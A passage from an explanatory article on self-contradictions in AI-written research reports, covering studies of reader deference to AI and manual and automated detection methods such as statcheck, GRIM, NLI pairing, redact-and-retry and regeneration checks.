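| TVIR-Agent with GLM-4.7 | 80.2 | 3.0–4.0 | 68.2 |
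| TVIR-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2 | 3.8–4.8 | 72.2 |

The judge found about one to five contradictions in an average report. The three systems with the lowest analysis scores have the three highest consistency scores, and the system with the highest analysis score has the lowest consistency score. Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. They don't test this, but a report with fewer claims probably has fewer chances to contradict itself, so a high consistency score may only mean that a report makes few claims.

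These figures are estimates by one judge, GPT-5.2. It may have flagged false contradictions, because its instructions were to be as strict as possible. It may also have missed real ones, because its instructions were to ignore any conflict that would disappear if the citation markers and reference list were removed. Repeating the evaluation three times changed the consistency scores very little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that the judge makes every time.

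When human annotators compared two reports on the same task, they agreed with the judge's overall text score about which was better 70% of the time. That score averages five measures, including consistency, so the agreement is weak evidence that the individual contradictions were real. The systems date from late 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how their successors rank.

### Conflicts that systems leave unresolved

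Yu and colleagues measured a related but different problem. They ran two deep research systems on 100 tasks and had GPT-5 check the record of each run for three kinds of error. One kind, "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias", means overlooking conflicts between sources or relying too heavily on one of them. It appeared in 10 of the 100 runs of Open Deep Research, which used GPT-5, and in 23 of the 100 runs of Step Deep Research, which used Step-3.5-Flash. The gap could come from the system or the model, since both differ.

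These figures don't measure how often reports contradict themselves. A report that follows one biased source throughout belongs in this category but may be consistent, and a report whose sources all agree can still contradict itself through bad arithmetic. The airport report has both kinds of problem. Besides the job totals, it gave direct spending connected with Rapid City's airport as $153 million, although a search result had put it at $295 million, and didn't explain the difference.

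Unresolved conflicts often occurred alongside invented content, meaning claims with little basis in the pages the system retrieved. For Open Deep Research, 9 of the 10 runs with unresolved conflicts or biased sourcing also had invented content, compared with 25 of all 100 runs. This fits the idea that a model fills gaps with invented figures, which may not agree with the rest of the report. But the pattern did not hold for Step Deep Research, where 18 of the 23 runs with these problems (78%) had invented content, compared with 80% of all its runs. Because these numbers are small, the link is only suggestive.

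### The effect of length

The best evidence on how length affects consistency comes from fiction. *Lost in Stories* found that the number of errors in the stories it examined rises roughly in proportion to the number of words, so a model may seem more consistent than other models simply because it writes less.

A rise in contradictions proportional to length is slower than the rise in pairs of claims. A text with 100 claims contains 4,950 pairs, and one with 200 contains 19,900, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the contradictions if every pair were equally likely to conflict. Presumably most claims in a long text are unrelated and so cannot conflict.

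Researchers adjust for length by counting errors per 10,000 words, and this rate doesn't always rise as stories get longer. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models have a lower rate at 12,000 words than at 3,000. The longer stories may still contain more errors in total. For example, three errors in a 3,000-word story would be a rate of 10, while six errors in a 12,000-word story would be a rate of 5. *ConWriter* treats length as a general risk factor that doesn't determine the rate in any one case.

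Counts of contradictions become unreliable in very long texts. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, when an LLM judge reads a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the story. The judge cannot list them all, so dividing the count by length makes the longest stories look better than they are. The researchers therefore have the judge look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking them against everything before.

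Stories are an imperfect guide to reports. Their facts are invented, so no sources can disagree, and they contain fewer totals and percentages. But comparing texts of different lengths poses the same problem for both, and the TVIR consistency score doesn't adjust for length. A system that writes two contradictions in 3,000 words gets the same score as one that writes two in 12,000 words, although the first system's contradiction rate is four times as high.

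## How can a reader find contradictions by hand?

Checking a report by hand is slow, so it makes sense to start with the claims that could change the decision. According to Lovering and colleagues, checking the tables in one financial report takes about four hours, and large teams can spend weeks on the full review of a company's annual filing. Comparing every claim with every other isn't practical. Finding joint inconsistencies like the one in the clinic report would also require checking larger groups of claims, and a report with 100 claims contains 161,700 groups of three.

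Six steps narrow the search:

1. Write down the recommendation and the claims it rests on.
2. List the figures behind those claims, each with its unit, date, denominator and source.
3. Compare the summary, body, tables and conclusion.
4. Recompute totals, shares, growth rates and payback periods.
5. Check that key terms keep one meaning.
6. Look for risks that one section names and the next ignores.

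The order is a judgement about which steps find the most serious errors for the least work, and it doesn't come from an experiment. The last two steps take more reading, and their findings are easier to dispute.

### Listing the claims

The reader can state the recommendation in one sentence, then ask of each claim behind it whether the recommendation would still hold if the claim were wrong. Suppose the clinic's managers will wait at most 18 months to recover their money. A payback period of 14 months is within that limit but one of 20 months is not, so the reader should first check the payback period and the cost and savings that determine it. The year the software company was founded can be checked later because it doesn't affect the recommendation.

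In a short report, the reader can list every figure. In a long one, the figures behind the decisive claims come first. It is safer to copy them exactly as printed, because rounding or converting a figure at this stage can hide a mismatch. The clinic report gives this list:

| Claim | Where | Unit and scope | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic should buy the software | Summary | One purchase | None given | The report's own analysis |
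| The payback period is 14 months | Summary | Months, but from the purchase or from first use? | None given | None given |
| The software costs $600,000 | Section 2 | Dollars, but for one year or the whole contract? | None given | None given |
| The software saves $30,000 a month | Section 4 | Dollars per month, but before or after running costs? | No starting month | None given |

The list puts figures from three parts of the report side by side, so the division is an obvious check. Gaps in the list are useful too. If the report doesn't specify whether the savings are net of running costs, the managers have reason to ask whoever commissioned it, even if the arithmetic works.

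### Comparing the parts of the report

The next step is to find every mention of each listed quantity in the report. Searching for the quantity's name works better than searching for its number, which finds only the passages that agree. For example, a late draft of Lovering and colleagues' own paper said the test set had 375 documents in one place and 420 in another, because the larger number included 45 financial reports from a separate collection. A search for "test set" would have found this conflict, which a search for "375" would have missed.

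Sentences containing "all", "only" or "except" are worth checking against the table they describe, since one row can refute them. In Lovering and colleagues' collection, an old book on prices states that retail prices in September 1919 tended to be below their expected level, except for hog products, wheat and potatoes. But its table gives the price of corn meal as 6.7 cents a pound, above the expected 5.5 cents, so the list of exceptions is incomplete.

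### Recomputing the figures

Most of the arithmetic needs only a calculator.

| Figure | Recalculation | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Add the parts | A difference too large for rounding |
| Shares of a whole | Add the shares | A sum further from 100% than rounding allows |
| Growth rate | (New value − old value) / old value | A rise from 4% to 5% described as growth of 1% |
| Average | Compare it with the smallest and largest values | An average outside that range |
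| Rate and total | Rate × number of items | A product that doesn't match the total |
| Payback period | Cost / monthly savings | A result that doesn't match the stated period |

For the clinic, the last row gives 600,000 / 30,000 = 20 months, six months more than the summary's figure and two months over the managers' limit.

Rounding a share to the nearest whole percentage changes it by at most half a point, so the total of five rounded shares can differ from 100% by at most 2.5 points. The five entries in the report on Chinese households add up to 106% on the most favourable reading that counts them all separately, so rounding can't explain the total.

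The rate check exposed another error in Lovering and colleagues' draft. A table gave one model's total running time as 6 hours for 420 documents and its time per document as 2.1 minutes, but 420 × 2.1 minutes is 14.7 hours.

Sometimes the arithmetic also suggests which figure is wrong. A computational linguistics paper that the researchers examined reports a precision of 43.24, a recall of 48.07 and an F1 score of 63.66 for one system. F1 is the harmonic mean, a type of average, of precision and recall:

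F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It must therefore lie between the two, and 63.66 does not. The formula gives 45.5. The same row continues with results on a second dataset, and moving 48.07 two places to the right nearly repairs both sets:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 in the table | F1 from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, as printed | 43.24 | 48.07 | 63.66 | 45.5 |
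| Second dataset, as printed | 51.46 | 57.51 | 52.32 | 54.3 |
| First dataset, after the move | 43.24 | 63.66 | 51.46 | 51.5 |
| Second dataset, after the move | 48.07 | 57.51 | 52.32 | 52.4 |

Someone probably put one number in the wrong column. In the second dataset, the printed F1 lies between precision and recall, so the error shows up only in the full calculation, not in a quick check of that range.

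### Checking terms and risks

A key term, such as "savings" in the clinic report, can change its meaning without any number changing. If the $30,000 in Section 4 is the value of staff time, the clinic recovers cash only by cutting paid hours or seeing more patients in that time. A payback period based on that figure would then not measure what the managers think it does. The simplest check is to write down what the term means where it first appears, then test that meaning in each later sentence that uses it. Names need the same check. Lovering and colleagues' draft listed one model among those tested but gave results for another with a very similar name.

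Risks are harder to check because a report can mention one and then ignore it without strictly contradicting itself. Zhao and colleagues describe a report for a user who was thinking of resigning to take up a fully funded PhD place at Princeton. One paragraph lists living costs and lost income as risks. The next discusses academic networks and higher starting salaries without explaining how the financial risk affects the choice. The researchers suggest adding a sentence that turns the risk into a condition, such as the savings a person would need before the long-term benefits could outweigh it.

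That repair also gives the reader a test, which is to check whether the conclusion includes a condition, a cost or a reason to dismiss each risk. Suppose Section 5 of the clinic report warned that the old and new systems would have to run side by side for six months, with no savings until the old one was switched off. The payback period would then be 26 months rather than 20. If the conclusion still relied on 14 months, it would reflect neither the correct arithmetic nor the six-month delay.

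Before recording a conflict, the reader should check the rest of the report, including the notes and appendices, for an explanation. The abstract of Lovering and colleagues' paper gives 196 as the number of suggestions a model made about 50 papers, but the averages in a later table imply about 208. An appendix explains that the difference is 12 already known inconsistencies, which the abstract leaves out.

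### Why readers miss contradictions

Lovering and colleagues missed five inconsistencies in a late draft of their own paper that two language models found. One likely reason is the distance between conflicting statements. In the clinic report, the summary's figure of 14 months may be several pages before Section 4, and nothing in Section 4 prompts a reader to go back to it. The reviewers who found only 43% of the contradictions in whole LegalWiz documents had a similar problem, but their result doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because a whole document also contains far more text to read.

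Fluent prose and deference to the analysis can also make contradictions harder to find. Readers may take a well-written explanation as a sign that the reasoning is sound. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affected 308 adults in the United States. Each person saw responses from a fictional AI system called Theta before answering eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, but the participants didn't know this.

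When responses had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with the wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Half of the responses had links to sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

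Deference is clearer in an experiment on medical decisions, reported in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The 162 participants, who reported medical training or clinical experience, answered questions from the United States medical licensing examination, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then revise their answers. Over 939 trials, the share of correct answers rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

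So the analyses helped on the whole, but in an average of 2.81% of trials, people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. That figure is small partly because its denominator includes trials in which the first answer was already wrong. Among people who started with the correct answer, 5.6% switched to a wrong one when the model was right, and 10.3% did so when the model was wrong.

The researchers also coded people's stated reasons for their revisions. In 58.9% of the coded cases, they found signs of what they call authority bias, where people deferred to the analysis because they saw it as a reliable or expert source. One participant gave up a correct answer after reading that an ear full of wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, although the patient reported hearing well.

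"Bias" may be too harsh a word for some of this. The models were right in 65% of trials and the participants' first answers in fewer than half, so following the model was often sensible. In 32 trials, the model was wrong but the participant still changed a wrong answer to the correct one. These participants may have used something in the analysis while rejecting its conclusion, or they may have benefited from a second look at the question.

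Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a reader who begins with the report's conclusion may give it too much weight, although the study didn't test whether people notice contradictions. Readers can guard against this by calculating the decisive figure before looking at the summary. A manager who had already worked out 20 months from Sections 2 and 4 would probably notice the discrepancy on reading "14 months" in the summary.

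### Do visible contradictions make readers more careful?

Kim and colleagues also examined what happens when an explanation contradicts itself. They had asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer to each of 12 questions was correct, and 3 of the 12 explanations contained contradictions the researchers hadn't planted. In one, ChatGPT stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. As with the clinic's figures, any two of these statements are compatible, but all three can't be true, because 213 / 430 is just under 50%.

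| Wrong response from Theta | Number of responses | Participants who gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent explanation | 461 | 83.3% |
| Inconsistent explanation | 155 | 69.7% |
| No explanation | 616 | About 73% |

People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent, and the share who answered correctly rose from 16.7% to 30.3%. Agreement was close to the level with no explanation (bottom row), so the contradiction may have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

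Nearly 70% of people still gave the wrong answer, even though the contradiction was in a single paragraph of fewer than 180 words. They rated the inconsistent explanations only slightly lower as justifications than the consistent ones, at 5.13 out of 7 against 5.59. Many may not have noticed the contradiction, and others may have noticed it but trusted the answer anyway. The experiment doesn't separate these groups, although 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its responses were contradictory.

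The evidence has two other weaknesses. The inconsistent explanations belonged to three questions, so people may have doubted those answers for reasons unrelated to the contradiction. None of Theta's correct answers came with an inconsistent explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also lead readers to reject correct answers.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to long reports. Kim and colleagues expected that most people could notice the inconsistencies because the responses were short and needed no specialist knowledge. They warn that a contradiction may have little or no effect in a long, complex text where it is hard to detect. They didn't test this, but it seems likely, since readers have to notice a contradiction before it can make them more careful.

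An earlier study by the same researchers gives an example of how noticing a contradiction can help. They watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and one participant noticed that it had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006. The participant asked follow-up questions over three more rounds, checked the individual facts and reached the correct answer.

### How much trained readers disagree

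Even trained readers who are looking for inconsistencies often disagree about what they have found. When financial experts graded a model's flags for Lovering and colleagues, their agreement before discussion was low (kappa = 0.31).

Zhao and colleagues' results help separate disagreement about consistency from disagreement about reports in general. Their annotators all had at least a master's degree in a field such as linguistics, philosophy or technical writing. In one test, three of them compared the same 200 pairs of reports under three sets of instructions. With no written criteria, their agreement on which report was better overall, measured by kappa, was 0.37. Fixed definitions of the eight aspects of logical quality raised it to 0.67, and instructions tailored to each pair raised it to 0.71.

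Annotators agreed much less on consistency than on the other seven aspects. Under the fixed definitions, its kappa was 0.35, while the others ranged from 0.64 to 0.74. The tailored instructions gave annotators a specific question, pointed them to the passages to inspect and supplied examples of good and bad answers. With these instructions, the kappa for consistency rose to 0.42. That gain was as large as for any other aspect, but agreement on consistency was still the lowest of the eight.

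Unlike an ordinary reader, the annotators judged which of two reports was more consistent, and they didn't have to list the contradictions in either. Two people could find the same errors and still disagree about which report was worse, for example if one report had a single impossible total and the other had three conflicting dates. Low agreement on this task therefore doesn't prove that people disagree about individual contradictions.

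The financial experts did judge individual cases, and some of their difficulty probably came from flags that were useful but not strict contradictions. After discussion, they classed about 53% of the flags on FIND documents as real inconsistencies and about 67% as at least useful to someone checking the document. Lovering and colleagues' own abstract contains a borderline case. It reports that the best model found 64% of the planted inconsistencies, but also that even the best models miss "almost half". One of the models used to check the draft flagged this wording because 36% is not almost half. The researchers counted the comment as helpful but disagreed and kept the wording, although a strict reader could reasonably agree with the flag.

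These disagreements are a reason to have two people check an important report separately and then compare their lists. A useful entry contains the exact passages, their page numbers and any calculation, so the second person can judge the conflict without repeating the search. They can verify "Summary: 14 months; Sections 2 and 4: 600,000 / 30,000 = 20 months" in a few seconds, but an entry like "The payback period seems wrong" is likely to start an argument. The two checkers can settle many of the remaining cases by discussing them, as the financial experts did, but some will depend on what the writer meant by a word like "savings" or "almost".

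## How do automated checks search for contradictions?

Programs can search a report much faster than a person can, but they don't all look for the same thing. Automated checks fall into five families:

| Family | What the program works from | What counts as a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checks | Figures and references in a known format | A recalculated figure differs from the printed one, or a reference has no target |
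| Claim pairing | Claims from the report, two at a time | A model labels the pair a contradiction |
| Single prompt | The whole report | A model lists it, with quotations |
| Regeneration | One sentence and the text before it | A model writes the sentence again and gives a different answer |
| Constraint solving | Claims in the form of equations and logical rules | No set of values satisfies them all |

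The clinic report is a hard test for these methods because its cost, savings and payback period conflict only when all three are compared, and the payback period appears in the summary, before the two figures that contradict it.

### Recalculating figures and looking up references

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule without a model's judgement, so it gives the same result every time. For totals, the program finds each table row labelled "total", adds up the other rows and flags any difference too large to be due to rounding. On the school district's table, it would flag the total for 2019–2020. For cross-references, it collects every mention of a table, figure or numbered source and looks for an item with that number. This would catch a reference to a figure that doesn't exist, but it would miss the error in the labour-market paragraph, which points to a table of occupations, because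 a table with that number exists.

The arithmetic is easy, but the program has to recognise which numbers to use. To check the clinic's payback period, it would need the formula and a way to find the cost and savings in ordinary sentences, where they can be described in many ways.

The program statcheck avoids this problem by reading only one rigid format. Psychologists often report a significance test in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), for example "t(28) = 2.14, p = .04". The test statistic, 2.14, measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if there were no real effect. The degrees of freedom, 28, depend on the sample size. The p-value, .04, is the probability of a departure at least that large if there were no effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so the three numbers can be jointly inconsistent, like the clinic's.

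Nuijten and Polanin (2020), in *statcheck*, describe an algorithm with four steps:

1. Convert the article from a PDF or web page to plain text.
2. Search the text for results in APA format.
3. Recalculate each p-value from its test statistic and degrees of freedom.
4. Flag an inconsistency if the recalculated and printed p-values don't match, and a "gross inconsistency" if only one of them is statistically significant (normally, below .05).

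Suppose an article reports "t(28) = 2.00, p = .04". The recalculated p-value is about .055, so the result is significant as printed but not as recalculated, and statcheck would flag a gross inconsistency. The program allows for rounding, so if the reported test statistic is 2.5, it accepts any p-value that fits a statistic from 2.45 to 2.54. If a term such as "one-tailed" appears anywhere in the article, statcheck also accepts a p-value that would be correct for a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction only. A wrong p-value could therefore pass because the article describes a different test as one-tailed.

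Nuijten and Polanin cite an earlier comparison with manual coding, by a team that included statcheck's original developers. In that comparison, statcheck caught between 85.3% and 100% of the inconsistent results, depending on the settings, and correctly passed between 96.0% and 100% of the consistent ones. Some false alarms arise when researchers run several tests and multiply each p-value by the number of tests to allow for chance findings. The adjusted p-value then no longer matches its test statistic, although nobody has made a mistake. This is probably a small problem in psychology, since *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* found the adjustment's name, "Bonferroni", in only 0.3% of 30,717 papers.

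Coverage is a bigger limitation. Nuijten and Polanin ran statcheck on 402 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones), and only 87 had results in APA format in the running text. Of those 87, 39.1% contained at least one inconsistency and 8% at least one gross inconsistency. Some of the other 315 may have had no significance tests, while others may have put them in tables, which statcheck often can't read because the degrees of freedom are in the caption. So when statcheck flags nothing in a report, it may have been unable to read the results.

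Most mismatches don't change the conclusion. Of 150 results in systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of social research, 27 were inconsistent but only 2 grossly so (*Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews*). The error may also lie in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom rather than the p-value (*Transparency, quality, and statistical consistency of meta-analytic systematic reviews*).

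### The GRIM test

GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", needs even less information than statcheck. When people answer a question with whole numbers, the sum of their answers must also be a whole number. GRIM multiplies the reported mean by the number of answers, finds the whole-number sums closest to the product, and checks whether either gives the reported mean after rounding. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. The product is 174.5, and the closest sums, 174 and 175, give means of 6.96 and 7.00, so a mean of 6.98 is impossible.

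GRIM catches a smaller share of wrong means as the sample grows. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur (.00, .05, .10 and so on), so a randomly wrong mean would still pass about one time in five. With 50 answers, it would pass half the time, and with 100 or more, every mean with two decimals is possible. The same reasoning works for percentages, which are more common in business reports. 37% of 20 customers is impossible, because 7 customers are 35% and 8 are 40%.

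The test also depends on having the right number of answers. A mean of 3.48 becomes possible if 21 people answered, since 73/21 rounds to 3.48. A failed test could therefore mean that someone miscounted the participants. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a meta-analysis of animal studies, applied GRIM to 11 studies and found potential inconsistencies in seven. Leaving out all seven made no material difference to the combined results.

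### Labelling pairs of claims

Most claims in a report don't belong to a formula, so a program has to compare them by meaning. One approach has four steps:

1. Split the report into claims, keeping the subject, quantity, unit, date and scope of each.
2. Form pairs of claims.
3. Have a model label each pair.
4. Flag the pairs with the label "contradiction".

Researchers call the task of labelling how two claims relate natural language inference (NLI). The label is entailment if the first claim implies the second, contradiction if the two can't both be true, and neutral otherwise. "The software costs $600,000" entails "The software costs more than half a million dollars" and contradicts "The software costs $420,000". It is neutral towards "The software saves $30,000 a month".

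The search is difficult because there are so many pairs of claims. A report with 300 claims has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. Suppose five pairs are real contradictions, and the model finds 90% of contradictions but also flags 1% of compatible pairs. The table shows the expected results if the program checks every pair, and if it first narrows the search to 600 pairs on related subjects.

| | All pairs | Related pairs only |
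|---|---|---|
| Pairs to check | 44,850 | 600 |
| Real contradictions among them | 5 | 5 |
| True flags | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| False flags | About 448 | About 6 |
| Precision | 1% | 43% |

Compatible pairs outnumber contradictions by almost 9,000 to one, so without the filter, even a 1% false-alarm rate would leave a reader about 100 flags to check for each real contradiction.

The figures in the right-hand column are optimistic because they depend on the filter keeping all five contradictions and on the false-alarm rate staying at 1%. If the filter lost one contradiction, the expected number of true flags would fall to 3.6, and no later step could recover the missing pair. The false-alarm rate could also rise, because two claims about the cost of software are easier to mistake for a contradiction than one about software and one about parking. At 5%, there would be about 30 false flags rather than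 6.

Deußer, Leonhard and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Inconsistencies and Contradictions in Financial Reports Using Large Language Models*, worked with 30 published financial reports from Germany, averaging 261 paragraphs each. They estimated that comparing every pair of paragraphs with GPT-4 would cost up to $68,471 at the prices of the time. Instead, they converted each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped it with the ten paragraphs whose embeddings were most similar. They then used GPT-4 to look for contradictions within each group. This lowered the maximum cost to $582, and merging groups that overlapped heavily reduced it to $393.

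Larger groups need fewer calls to the model, but each call contains more irrelevant text. To measure the effect, Deußer and colleagues planted contradictions in other financial reports and gave GPT-4 the conflicting paragraphs with a growing number of their neighbours. Its recall fell as they added text. Even with no extra paragraphs, GPT-4 found only about 10 of the 33 contradictions in one set of five reports, a count inferred from the published F1 score and the absence of false alarms. It did far better on a separate set of sentence pairs, with an F1 score of 93%. The amount of text was not the only difference, since some of the planted contradictions required arithmetic or general knowledge to detect.

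Mantravadi and colleagues use two models to label sentence pairs. Their program pairs each sentence in a legal-style document with up to five of the most similar sentences, and a small NLI model labels each pair. If the label is "contradiction", or if the model's confidence is 70% or less, GPT-4o, a larger language model, also labels the pair. When the two models disagree, the scoring formula uses the label from the more confident one.

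The researchers compared this combination with each model alone on 100 pairs of statements from within the same documents. The published scores imply that 38 of the pairs were real contradictions, so the number of false flags can be calculated.

| Method | Recall | Precision | False flags among 62 compatible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model alone | 81.6% | 37.3% | 52 |
| GPT-4o alone | 76.3% | 74.4% | 10 |
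| Both | 89.5% | 89.5% | 4 |

The NLI model flagged most of the compatible pairs, but it may not flag most pairs in an ordinary report. The researchers built the test from pairs that at least one method had flagged, plus contradictions they had planted, so it contains few easy cases. The comparison between methods is more informative than the rates.

Another drawback of their filter is that it discards numbers, bullet points and sentences of fewer than ten words, so it would drop "The payback period is 14 months" before it reached any model. Short sentences with one figure are common in summaries and often contain the decisive claims.

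Labeling every pair correctly would not reveal the clinic's error, because any two of the three figures are compatible and the correct label is "neutral" each time. A program could check groups of three instead, but 300 claims make 4,455,100 such groups. Deußer and colleagues offer a partial solution by giving the model at least 11 paragraphs at once. Their method would help here only if the paragraphs with the clinic's cost, savings and payback period were similar enough to be grouped together.

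### Asking for every inconsistency at once

A simpler method is to give a language model the whole report and ask it to list every inconsistency, with exact quotations from each conflicting passage. The program can then search the report for the quotations to catch any the model invented. This method doesn't require forming pairs, and the model can in principle detect a conflict among three figures. The judge that Ma and colleagues use to count contradictions in deep research reports uses a method of this kind.

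The quotations are essential, because a bare "yes, this report contradicts itself" leaves the reader to repeat the search. Researchers at American Express studied how well models supply this evidence in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. They score each inconsistent document in three ways:

- **Evidence hit** is 1 if the model quotes every inconsistent sentence, and 0 otherwise.
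- **Evidence precision** is the share of the quoted sentences that are inconsistent.
- **Evidence recall** is the share of the inconsistent sentences that the model quotes.

A model could get a perfect hit score by quoting the entire document, which is why the researchers added the precision score. They also proposed a method called redact-and-retry:

1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and, if so, which sentences conflict.
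2. Delete the sentences it quotes and ask again about the shortened document.
3. Repeat until the model answers no.
4. Give the model all the quoted sentences and ask it to select the inconsistent ones, keeping at least one.

Deleting the quoted sentences stops the model from returning them again and leaves less text to search. The researchers tested the method on 449 inconsistent and 442 consistent documents, averaging about 38 sentences. Each inconsistent document had one sentence that conflicted with the rest. They then joined these documents in pairs to make 224 longer ones with two such sentences each. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

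| Method | Found the one inconsistent sentence | Evidence precision | Average sentences quoted | Found both sentences in joined documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 53.6% | 26.7% | 2.1 | 0% |
| Several runs with a majority vote | 55.6% | 22.3% | 3.0 | 4.6% |
| One prompt, then self-review | 49.0% | 24.3% | 2.1 | 0% |
| Redact-and-retry without the final selection | 63.4% | 20.3% | 6.4 | 35.1% |
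| Redact-and-retry with the final selection | 57.1% | 28.9% | 2.3 | 5.4% |

With one prompt, GPT-4o never found both inconsistent sentences in a joined document. It quoted about two sentences on average, so it probably reported one conflicting pair and stopped. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking whether the document contained "any" contradictions instead of asking for all of them. A reader who uses a single prompt should ask for every contradiction, but shouldn't assume that the resulting list is complete.

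Retrying helped a great deal, but the final selection undid most of the gain. At that stage, the model works from the quoted sentences without the document, so it may have no way to tell what a sentence conflicts with. The researchers prefer the version with the selection because its lists are shorter. That version did modestly better than a single prompt with GPT-4o, but with the weaker Llama 3.2 90B it found the inconsistent sentence slightly less often (40.8% against 41.2%). For an important report, it may be better to skip the selection and have a person read six sentences instead of two.

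The precision scores understate performance. Models are prompted for sentences that contradict each other, but in the original set only one sentence per document counts as correct. A model that quoted exactly the right pair would score 50% precision.

False alarms are a more serious problem. GPT-4o reported a contradiction in 39.9% of the consistent documents. Redact-and-retry can't correct this, because it keeps the first answer and its final selection must return at least one sentence. Self-review reduced the rate to 14.4%, but GPT-4o then recognised only 67.0% of the inconsistent documents, down from 76.3%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better with any of these methods.

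Deleting sentences can also hide an error. Suppose the clinic report gave the cost as $600,000 in Section 2 and $650,000 in an appendix. If the model quoted both sentences and the program deleted them, no cost would remain to compare with the payback period, so the retry would miss the second conflict.

### Writing the same sentence twice

A model can also produce its own second version of a claim. If it gives one birth year for a scientist and then another when asked again in the same context, at least one of them is wrong. *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses such contradictions to find and remove false statements without looking anything up. A hallucination is invented or unsupported content in a model's output.

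Their algorithm goes through a text sentence by sentence:

1. **Trigger.** A small program breaks the sentence into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "he", "was born" and "on August 15, 1955". The language model receives the topic, the preceding sentences, and the subject and relation without the object. It then writes a new sentence that fills the gap.
2. **Detect.** A language model compares the original sentence with the new one, explains whether they contradict each other, and concludes with yes or no.
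3. **Revise.** If the answer is yes, the model rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting information.

The program repeats the process three times and deletes any sentence that still produces a contradiction. Leaving out only the object is a compromise, because asking the model to rephrase the whole sentence would give it too little freedom to contradict itself, and asking it to continue the text might produce a sentence about something else.

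In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. On the second attempt, it gave the year as 1960. The revision said only that he was born in the United States. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957, so keeping either year would have left an error. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false.

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on 360 encyclopedia-style descriptions. Four models each wrote three descriptions of each of 30 subjects. ChatGPT contradicted 17.7% of its own sentences when it wrote them again. The rate was 15.7% for GPT-4, 19.0% for Llama 2 70B and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B. These figures measure how often a model's second attempt at a sentence contradicted its first, not how often two sentences in the same text conflicted. They are closer to a measure of run-to-run consistency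 than to the contradictions per report that Ma and colleagues counted.

ChatGPT was fairly good at detecting these contradictions, with F1 scores of 79% to 84% depending on which model had written the text. GPT-4 did slightly better on ChatGPT's sentences, with an F1 score of 86.5%. The two open models did much worse on the same sentences, mainly because they missed many contradictions, with a recall of 45.8% for Llama 2 and 25.1% for Vicuna.

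With ChatGPT as the reviser, the method removed 89.5% of the contradictions from ChatGPT's texts and 76.3% from GPT-4's, with little loss of fluency. Mündler and colleagues also report that the revised texts kept between 95% and 101% of the informative content. That measure is generous because it counts every sentence that doesn't trigger a contradiction as informative. The revised sentence about Freeman would count even though it omits his date of birth. If the same procedure removed the payback period from the clinic report, the text would be more consistent but would no longer answer the managers' question.

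The method's greatest strength is that it can detect contradictions even when no reference source covers the claims. The researchers could not verify or refute 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search. They also tested the method on short factual questions, where giving ChatGPT passages meant to be relevant lowered the rate of detected contradictions from 18.2% to 12.7%. Many of the remaining contradictions arose when the passages were irrelevant or lacked the crucial fact, as can happen in a deep research report.

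However, detecting contradictions this way took 79 times as many tokens as writing the original text, and detecting and revising them took 90 times as many. This cost about 5 cents for a ten-sentence description. But every prompt includes all the text before the sentence being checked, so the total length of the prompts grows with the square of the text's length. A report ten times as long could need up to 100 times as many tokens.

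Regeneration is also poorly suited to finding internal inconsistencies. Mündler and colleagues note that it compares two versions of a sentence at the same position and doesn't search for conflicts between different positions. In the clinic report, the payback period appears in the summary, before any cost or savings figures. A model rewriting that sentence would again have no figures to calculate from, and if it wrote 14 months both times, the check would find nothing. If the sentence came after Section 4, the model would have the cost and savings and might calculate 20 months.

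The four models in the experiment are several generations old, so the 17.7% rate is a poor guide to current ones. Later projects by Mantravadi and colleagues, the American Express researchers, and Ma and colleagues also use a language model as judge, but apply it to statements already in the document.

### Turning claims into constraints

A solver is a program that takes a list of conditions and determines whether any set of values can satisfy all of them. To use one on a report, a language model or a person first translates the claims into equations and logical rules. The clinic's figures become four constraints:

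cost = 600,000

savings = 30,000

13.5 ≤ payback < 14.5

payback = cost / savings

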